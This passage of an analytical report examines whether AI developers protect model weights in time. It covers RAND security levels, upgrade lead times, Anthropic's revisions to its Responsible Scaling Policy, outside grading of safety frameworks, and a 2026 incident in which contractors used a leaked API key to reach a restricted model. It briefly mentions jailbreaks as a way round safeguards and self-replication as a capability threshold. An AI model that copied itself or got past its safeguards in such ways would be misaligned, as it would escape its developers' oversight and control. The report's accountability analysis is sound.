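Suppose a company's security is at SL3, which can withstand criminal groups, and its models require SL3. The company then develops a new model whose weights are valuable enough for a state to try to steal, so it needs SL4. Meanwhile, similar tools let criminal groups carry out attacks that only states could manage before. The company can now reliably stop only the weaker attackers of SL2, so its protection gap has grown from zero to two levels.

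A model's weights become more valuable once training produces them, but attackers get better tools only when they gain access to a comparable model. A developer can delay this access by limiting who may use its model, unless someone else releases an equivalent. Anyone who steals the weights gets both a valuable asset and an unrestricted hacking tool to use against the next target.

The loss of protection is also uneven. Better software exploits help with the 15 of RAND's 38 attack routes that use ordinary weaknesses in computer security, and perhaps with a few others, but they don't help anyone bribe an engineer or tamper with a delivery of chips. A company that has spent heavily on guards and vetting but runs a large, complicated software system stands to lose the most protection.

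Defenders can use frontier models too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. If a developer finds and fixes its own flaws before attackers do, its protection could improve on balance. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, doubts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that this will happen without outside help. He argues that attackers can use a new tool immediately, whereas defenders often need to evaluate it, get approval and then install fixes across critical systems. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Patching takes days or weeks, but reaching a higher security level takes much longer.

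### How long the upgrades take

RAND designed its SL3 standard so that companies could implement it in stages within six to 12 months. This is RAND's estimate of what is feasible, so a company with little security in place, or with many products that depend on unrestricted access to the weights, will probably need close to 12 months or longer.

Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 run to years. In 2024 RAND urged companies to begin investing immediately, when some of the equipment for SL5 did not yet exist. In 2025 Nevo judged that the United States was still "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), spoke of three years, preferably less, in *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025. She thought the work needed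 to happen in one to two years and that the effort was "probably about three years late". The 2028 or 2029 target is therefore an estimate of what a determined effort might achieve, and the people who set it do not think it is early enough.

SL4 presumably falls in between. Buying the equipment and hiring the specialists it requires takes longer than changing settings, but most of this can be done with existing technology.

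A company can add many SL3 measures to the systems it already has. SL5 takes much longer because much of the work involves buildings, chips and people, which a company can't change at short notice.

The buildings have to meet much of the specification that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets, including shielding against leaking radio signals, controlled entrances that admit one person at a time, and protected cable routes. Including such features in the original design is simpler and cheaper than adding them to a finished data centre, which is sometimes impossible, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The paper, which draws on consultations with 21 experts, warns that operators are building at an unprecedented rate and that the new centres are not on track to withstand advanced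 state attackers. Each such centre that opens may later have to be rebuilt or replaced. Nevo proposes to start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that only run finished models, then move on to full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

Chips are even harder to change, because an AI developer usually buys them from another company. Thiergart and colleagues write that the security features missing from current chips take years to develop, and that developers have to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed. A developer that asks later must wait for the next generation of chips.

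Vetting staff is slow for different reasons. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens and would be hard to replace. Telling each person only what they need to know, as secret programmes usually do, would also slow research more than companies could accept. The draft SL5 standard proposes five grades of private vetting instead of government clearances. A company could start interviewing referees immediately, but legislators would have to pass the law that might give it access to government records.

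The Task Force wants companies to do the slow work in advance, getting the buildings, chips and procedures ready so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would have to prepare early, but it would bear the burden of working under SL5 rules only after it switched.

AI may shorten some of these times, probably the ones that are already short. Models can find flaws, write patches and test defences, as the Palo Alto example suggests, but they will do much less to speed up a construction permit or a background check. The physical and human parts of security are therefore likely to fall further behind as AI speeds up research.

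### Working out when to start

The latest safe start date is

S = T − L,

where T is the date on which a company expects to cross a capability threshold and L is the lead time of the upgrade.

Suppose a developer decides that any model scoring 184 on Epoch AI's index will need SL3. This threshold is invented, and a real one would refer to a specific danger. Epoch AI's line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and at 14 points a year it would reach 184 on about 1 January 2028. If the developer needs 12 months to reach SL3, it has to start by 1 January 2027, but if it needs only six, it can wait until July 2027.

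Models improve a great deal while a security upgrade is under way. If the length of tasks they can complete doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during an upgrade that takes L months.

| Measure | Growth rate | Growth during a 12-month upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | 14 points a year | 14 points |
| METR's task length | Doubles every 4 months | 8 times |
| AISI's hacking task length | Doubles every 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
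| Lyptus Research's hacking task length | Doubles every 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

A company that designs its defences against today's attackers may therefore finish them when the available tools can handle hacking tasks four to six times as long as today's tools can. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more successful break-ins, but the designers should at least plan for the tools they expect attackers to have when the work is finished.

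The forecast could easily be off by a year. Suppose that in November 2025 a company had set its threshold at hacking tasks 16 times as long as models could then manage, which is four doublings. Using AISI's estimate at the time of eight months per doubling, the company would have expected to cross the threshold in July 2028 and planned to start a 12-month upgrade by July 2027. Three months later, AISI's new estimate of 4.7 months would have moved the crossing to May 2027 and the latest start to May 2026, taking 13 months from the company's preparation time. In April, Mythos Preview exceeded that trend as well.

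The next table uses the earlier example of the developer that expects to reach its threshold on 1 January 2028. The developer starts the upgrade on 1 January 2027 and finishes exactly a year later. Only the date it actually crosses the threshold changes. The last column applies AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

| Actual crossing | Time without the required protection | Growth in hacking task length by the time the upgrade is finished |
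|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 12 months | 5.9 times the threshold |
| 1 July 2027 | 6 months | 2.4 times the threshold |
| 1 January 2028 | None | At the threshold |
| 1 January 2029 | None, a year to spare | Still below the threshold |

The second row shows what would happen if progress on Epoch AI's index doubled to 28 points a year from January 2027. In the first row, the developer starts building the protection on the day it needs it. Its weights are then exposed for a year, and by the end of that year it may hold models far more dangerous than the one that first crossed the threshold. Building the protection a year too early would result only in a year of extra expense and some inconvenience to researchers.

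The developer should therefore allow a margin, m, and start by

S = T − L − m.

A five-month margin would cover most of the ordinary scatter around Epoch AI's general trend. Seven months would cover a jump in hacking ability like Mythos Preview's, and 13 months would cover the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for that jump. If the upgrade takes 12 months and the developer allows the 13-month margin, a developer expecting to cross the threshold in January 2028 would have needed to start in December 2025.

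The same calculation is much less reassuring for SL5. If a company expected to need SL5 on 1 January 2028 and the work took three years, it had to start by 1 January 2025, two months before the Task Force existed. If it expected to need SL5 a year later, it had to start by January 2026, which has also passed. No forecast of AI progress is reliable over three years, a period in which METR's current doubling time would imply tasks 512 times as long. A company that waits for a convincing forecast before it orders the building will almost certainly be too late.

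Preparing in advance makes this problem much smaller. If a company already had the building, chips and vetted staff, and could switch to SL5 in six months as the Task Force intends, it would not have to decide until July 2027. Hacking tasks would grow by a factor of about 2.4 during the switch, and forecasts over that span are at least useful. But the company would have to pay for expensive facilities years before anyone could show that it needs them.

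## Checking developers' security commitments against their dates

Several developers have promised to protect their model weights better once their models reach certain abilities. They publish these promises in what are usually called frontier safety frameworks, which outsiders can use to work out when a protection was due and whether it was in place on time. But developers write the frameworks themselves and can revise them, so a revision may make a late upgrade count as on time.

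Some frameworks can't be checked this way. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine published frameworks contain capability thresholds and eleven cover the security of weights. At least two companies have therefore promised to secure their weights without naming a capability that would require stronger security.

### From a test result to a security upgrade

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and an if-then commitment attaches a level of protection to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, covers every step from the first test to the finished upgrade. Its protections come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with one standard for security and another for preventing misuse by customers. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security should stop criminal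 gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, but expected it to stop states from stealing weights.

| If a model can | its weights need |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 security |
| Substantially improve a moderately resourced state's work on such weapons | ASL-4 security (expected) |
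| Do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

Only the last of these thresholds came with a number. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The threshold was two years' worth of that growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold.

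Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested thoroughly. A model met this standard if it performed as though it had four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic then tested qualifying models thoroughly, ideally finishing within about a month. The testers used versions without safety training, since a thief could remove that training.

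Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It then had to meet the ASL-3 standards and confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. If ASL-3 security was not ready, Anthropic had to "act promptly" to reduce the risk, for example by moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place. But the policy did not define "promptly" in days, so an outsider could not tell when a stopgap was late.

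Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic listed it as something to keep studying, partly because the same skills help defenders. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped even that entry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. So when Mythos Preview's hacking ability jumped in April 2026, it crossed no cyber threshold in the policy, although the jump made the model's weights more attractive to thieves.

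### What six developers promise

The table below compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with those of four other US companies and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The first row uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The next four rows describe the 2025 frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined, and add information from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

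| Developer | Threshold | Security required | Attackers excluded | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automation or a doubling in the pace of AI research | At least ASL-3 for weapons; about SL4 at the higher thresholds, but only as advice to the whole industry | Under ASL-3: states that target Anthropic, about ten groups with state-level resources, and staff who can reach the weights | Version 2.2 covered stored models; since version 3.0, some internal models require an updated risk report |
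| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Detailed measures and outside audits for High, little detail for Critical | Unspecified, because OpenAI states no target | Development stops at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | A recommended RAND level for each | Those above the RAND level chosen | Covered by its updated framework |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | At the top level, access for only a small number of experts | The access rule names no class of attacker | Development stops if safeguards fail |
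| xAI | No ability tied to a security level | "Appropriate" standards, without details | Unspecified | A shutdown is optional |
| Z.ai | No published framework | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to compare with an outside assessment because it uses RAND levels. Using these levels also makes clear which attackers the promise excludes, since a company that aims for SL3 doesn't claim to stop the leading state groups that SL4 is meant for. An outsider can check whether OpenAI's listed measures exist, but not whether OpenAI thinks they would stop a given attacker. Meta's threshold depends on its competitors, because a model can't "uniquely enable" something that a rival's model already makes possible.

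The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, so the entries about halting development may overstate what OpenAI and Meta still promise.

According to Stelling and colleagues, Z.ai is one of six companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. Z.ai still had none by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no framework either, but they never signed the Seoul pledge. A security promise would do little for weights that a developer intends to publish, though it could protect them before release.

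### Anthropic's record, date by date

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under this policy the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since published at least eight revisions and keeps a public list of changes, so anyone can compare the versions.

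A company can reduce its lag, the time from a protection's due date to its completion, by finishing the work sooner. It can also revise its commitment to set a later due date or relax the requirement until its existing protection meets it.

Extending a deadline can make late work count as early even though nobody worked faster, as a minor case from 2024 shows. Anthropic's first policy required tests of dangerous abilities every three months, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges finishing one round three days late. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, extended the interval to six months, so the same round would have been almost three months early under the new rule. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of better methods. That is a sensible reason, and the delay itself did little harm.

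Version 2.0 made larger changes too. The first policy had treated a model's early ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic now thought that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not call for ASL-3, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further tests and faster preparation. It also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 measures with descriptions of what the protection should achieve.

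On the same day, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 security. Among other measures, the plan called for several people to approve access to the weights and for fake weight files that would reveal intruders. Anthropic announced ASL-3 protection 219 days (about seven months) later, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. That interval falls within RAND's estimate of six to 12 months for SL3, but Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place when it published the plan.

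By then Anthropic had removed two further obligations. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning of ASL-4 abilities. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of Opus 4's release that the latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later added that the latest version did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, though Obsolete noted that it still lacked the detailed warning tests. Anthropic's list of changes shows that it dropped the promise in version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release. Anthropic said it did so because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead review all its thresholds at each upgrade.

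The other change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. Until then, the only insiders that ASL-3 security was explicitly not required to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to any insider who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required protection against employees with neither kind of access, but they would find the weights much harder to steal.

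Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold was mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft, and only a few employees would be able to steal the weights. Having so few such employees reduces the chance of a theft but doesn't limit the damage. One employee who publishes the weights would give everyone a permanent, unguarded copy, whereas the company can block a jailbreak once it finds it. The exclusion also makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, so a company can satisfy ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

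When Anthropic announced the upgrade, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The company had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold and presented the upgrade as a precaution. But its policy required ASL-3 for any model that it could not show to be well below the threshold.

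The lag for ASL-3 security was zero when measured from the public release. But version 2.2 applied to storing a model as well as releasing it, and Anthropic must have had the weights before it sold access to them. If it spent the suggested month on thorough testing and the security was ready only on release day, the lag would be about 30 days. It would be shorter if Anthropic had finished the security earlier or used an adequate stopgap, and longer if the model had been a concern before testing began.

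The next table compares the lag for several promises before and after Anthropic rewrote them.

| Promise | Lag under the earlier wording | Lag under the later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities on schedule | 3 days (version 1.0) | Almost minus three months (version 2.0) |
| Define ASL-4, with warning tests, by the time ASL-3 applies | At least 278 days (version 1.0) | None, as Anthropic had dropped the promise (version 2.1) |
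| Protect Opus 4 from insiders who can reach the weights | Zero if the controls were good enough, otherwise still growing after release (version 2.1) | Zero, as the standard no longer covered them (version 2.2) |
| Reach state-proof security if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Would run from the day a model crosses the threshold (version 2.2) | No due date (version 3.0) |

The 278 days run from the release of Opus 4 to 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and ASL-4 was still largely undefined. The figure is a minimum because Anthropic originally promised to have the warning tests ready before training an ASL-3 model, and training comes before release.

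The insider row is uncertain for a different reason. Anthropic removed the requirement, but that doesn't prove it would have failed to meet it. At the launch, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, which suggests the work was unfinished but doesn't show whether the existing defences met the old standard.

Someone checking a developer's record should calculate the lag twice, once under the wording in force on the due date and once under the wording from a year earlier. If the results differ, they should look more closely at why and when the developer changed the wording. A revision eight days before a major release is more suspicious than one made a year ahead, when the company knew less about which requirements it would struggle to meet.

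Checking commitments against their dates is harder when companies don't explain their revisions. Stelling and colleagues compared successive frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some firm promises had become optional without a clear justification. xAI's draft set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking scores exceeded the draft's limits, and the final framework, released in August, omitted those thresholds. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which made it much harder for an outsider to tell when a model crosses the threshold.

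### Version 3.0 and the charge of retreat

The first of three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the trials end.

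The threshold for AI research had become just as difficult to assess. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, but said that ruling out that ability was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

This ambiguity makes it hard to date a crossing, but version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed whenever it couldn't rule that out, as it did with Opus 4. That rule couldn't help Anthropic persuade anyone else. The company had hoped that a crossing would be clear enough to convince other companies and governments to act, and its own uncertainty made that case weak.

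Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Its third was that a single company might not be able to achieve the highest levels of protection. As an example, Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

The difficulty of SL5 doesn't explain why Anthropic could not promise SL4. Version 2.2 called for ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states. The closest match on RAND's scale is SL4, which RAND did not describe as impossible. SL5 was still relevant to what Anthropic might eventually have had to provide, because the company had warned that its highest threshold might need something stronger than ASL-4.

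More broadly, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. A footnote in version 2.2 had already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

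Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

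Suppose a model crosses this higher weapons threshold while Anthropic's security is at SL3. If ASL-4 security is roughly SL4, the protection gap under version 2.2 would be one level. The gap would be zero when measured against the company's plan in version 3.4, but one level when measured against its advice to the industry.

Critics called the change a retreat. thezvi argues that fixed levels were meant to bind the company to actions that might later prove burdensome, or at least force it to admit that it had not taken them. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety but sets no fixed requirement that a model must meet before release. Each company would judge its own argument, which thezvi would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks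 across the board".

Anthropic anticipated part of this criticism. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Instead, it openly stated what it could not promise. It also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. These would describe any gap between its own protection and its advice to the industry, and would receive outside review in some circumstances. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky believes the new policy still serves the original goals, including putting pressure on the company to improve its safeguards.

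Anthropic is right that openly acknowledging a gap is better than weakening a standard to hide it. Stelling and colleagues also credit the company with explaining its reasons at length. But the risk reports can reveal a shortfall without obliging Anthropic to close it by any date. The critics have the stronger case on the narrower question of whether security arrives on time, because no one can show that a commitment is late if it has no due date.

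Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals, some with dates, that it says are not hard commitments. The February version, as thezvi describes it, aimed for automated investigation of attacks by 1 January 2027 and broad improvements in security by 1 July 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic meets these dates, but the dates don't move earlier if models improve faster than expected. Anthropic thought that AI could automate its research as early as the beginning of 2027. If that happened on 1 January and the broad security improvements arrived on schedule, they would come 181 days after the models that most needed them.

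Later amendments changed the thresholds in both directions. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that to meet the threshold, AI would have to double the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause. At the end of April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, the power to request external review of the risk reports. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. That threshold became stricter in one respect, because the February wording referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while version 3.4, in July, refers to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

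Under version 3.4, one way to cross the AI research threshold is for progress to become twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. METR recently estimated from Anthropic's internal data that progress there was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That estimate uses a different baseline, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But it is close enough that the threshold's exact wording could determine whether Anthropic's advice to the industry calls for SL4 now or later.

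### How outside graders score the frameworks

Two groups have graded frameworks across the industry. Stelling and colleagues, working with the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

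Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the rewrite.

The security scores are more relevant to weights, and they rank the companies differently. Amazon scored 74% for describing its security measures, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI zero. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for stating what level of security each capability calls for, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75% and OpenAI 10%. Meta had set out when it would need more protection but said little about how it would provide it, while OpenAI had done the reverse. Outsiders need both to judge whether a company's promise was adequate and whether the company kept it.

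Companies scored even lower for evidence that the measures would be sufficient. Amazon led with 50% because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to confirm that their security was adequate, and both scored 25% for it.

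These percentages grade documents, so a company with better security than Amazon but a shorter document could score lower. Amazon earned its high score with nearly three pages of detail, including the names of encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they scored whether a process existed, not how good it was. A threshold set far too high could still earn full marks for clarity. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about that company's 90%, although the researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score.

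The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, then averaged their grades. The experts used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, whole framework (2025) | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks (2026) |
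|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- |

Both rankings put Anthropic first, even though the institute's panel graded it after the rewrite. The panel still found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and gave it credit for external review. The rankings' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI had collected, though the panel assigned its own grades.

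The reviewers' main criticism was that every leading developer's framework leaves room to relax its requirements if competitors don't adopt similar ones, so one company's weaker standard can become another's reason to lower its own. They also found that thresholds rarely included numbers, which leaves the company to decide when a protection is due. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

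Neither group graded how well companies protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies rarely disclose enough about their security for outsiders to assess it. Anthropic's B- therefore reflects its published commitments and how it oversees them, and a company with much weaker defences could earn the same grade by making the same promises.

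## Finding out what protection is in place

Outside graders can score a company's written promises but can't inspect its servers. The public has to judge the actual protection from company publications, assessors' findings, security incidents and what legislators can get companies to disclose.

This evidence is more convincing when it counts against the company. A promise to take security seriously is weak evidence, because a company with poor security would make it too. An admission of weakness is more credible, because it embarrasses the company. An incident can prove that a control failed, but a company can go a year without one even if its controls don't work. The table ranks the evidence by how well it could show that weights are safe, starting with the strongest.

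| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test of the live system | Whether a skilled team could reach the weights on that date | Rarely public and soon out of date |
| Outside assessment from documents and interviews | Which measures exist and where they fall short | Assessors depend on what the company lets them see |
| Company risk report | Which attackers the company claims to stop | The company writes and redacts it |
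| Official inquiry | Facts that a company would not volunteer | A letter can go unanswered |
| Company statement | The company's public position | Too little detail to check |
| Incident | That a particular control failed | No information about controls that nobody attacked |

### What Anthropic discloses

An appendix on weight security in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report sorts attacks into six categories: staff devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, misuse of privileges and the removal of data. It also lists ten "notable" controls.

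Four of these make a stolen login less useful. Staff log in with hardware keys that don't work on a fake website, only approved devices can reach the systems that hold weights, users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network. Another four limit what an intruder could do once inside. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, Anthropic separates networks of different sensitivity, its cloud settings stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area, and a cap on outgoing data slows copying. Of the last two, one blocks unapproved software on staff devices and the other searches activity logs for anything unusual.

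All of this is sensible, but it isn't enough to work out a security level. Anthropic gives no figure for the cap on outgoing data, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also doesn't say how many people can copy the weights, a number RAND limits to 20 at SL3. None of the ten controls protects a building, although physical attacks are one of the six categories. Anthropic presumably has locks and guards and left them out of a list of highlights, but readers can't check how good they are.

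The appendix is more useful for showing which threats Anthropic doesn't claim to stop. The company repeats that its policy excludes targeted state attacks and insiders who can reach the weights, and admits that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

The successor, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of all 186 pages, the report's appendix lists ten controls. They are the same ten as in February. Over those months Anthropic's best model went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and then to an unreleased "Model 2", which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic may have strengthened every control in the meantime, but the list does not show it.

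Anthropic also redacted more in August than in February. In February it withheld text about one of the ten controls, and in August it withheld caveats on six without identifying them. The redactions are defensible because publishing the weak points of a defence would help thieves. But readers can tell only that more than half of the listed controls have some caveat, not how serious the caveats are.

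In August Anthropic added that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. It expects protecting weights to get harder for three reasons. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences are. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly. If the last point is right, a company that tightens access to its service has to tighten the protection of its weights at the same time.

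The first of these reasons relates to an older dispute. Anthropic sells its main models both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues from public documents that corporate espionage teams at Amazon or Google could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. If so, Anthropic would be breaking its promise to withstand corporate spies. Anthropic's side replied that its policy excludes this threat, and critics answered that nobody would read "insiders" to include another company's data-centre staff. Neither side had published a test of whether cloud staff could take the weights, so they argued about the policy's wording.

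### The ratings reported in December 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter. Other outlets repeated the story within a day but added no evidence. The accounts in Proto Thema and Daily Sabah don't specify who carried out the assessments, when they did so or which systems they examined.

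RAND's scale has no intermediate levels, so "slightly below level 3" strictly means that a company is at SL2 and has done much of the work for SL3. The shortfall could be minor or serious, since the phrase might describe both a company that lacks one layer of monitoring and a company that lets too many researchers copy the weights.

Some critics were willing to be named. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and former head of intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. *Closing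 the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, also puts frontier companies at broadly SL3. These judgements agree, though they may rest on some of the same information.

Anthropic's published standard requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, which makes the company's "at or slightly below" rating believable even with unnamed sources. OpenAI's rating has less support because its framework lists security measures without naming the attackers they should stop.

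Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and needs cooperation between industry and government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the story, an Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on the use of its development computers. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, but a delay is expensive, so it is better evidence of effort than a statement about priorities. Six weeks is short compared with the six to 12 months that RAND allows for reaching SL3. It would be enough to close some gaps at that level,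 but hardly enough to reach SL4.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the month of Claude Mythos Preview's restricted launch, contractors at a firm that labels training data for Anthropic used the model without permission. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, a French press account of the August report, says the key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for two of those weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of a warning from outside the company.

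According to Anthropic, the contractors never had the weights, so the company could end their access by cancelling a key, which would not have worked if they had a copy of the weights file.

People who use a model through its developer also face safeguards that are not part of the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models says that Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can reach directly, have identical weights. They differ in their safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and responses and block dangerous ones. Anyone who stole the public version's weights would therefore also have the restricted version, and Anthropic would have no record of the questions the stolen copy answered.

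Someone with two weeks' access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious damage, even without the weights. The incident was a failure of access control at a supplier, where a company's own rules are hardest to enforce. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its data contractors.

The way Anthropic found out matters as much as the flaw, because other failures that it disclosed in 2026 came to light in similar ways:

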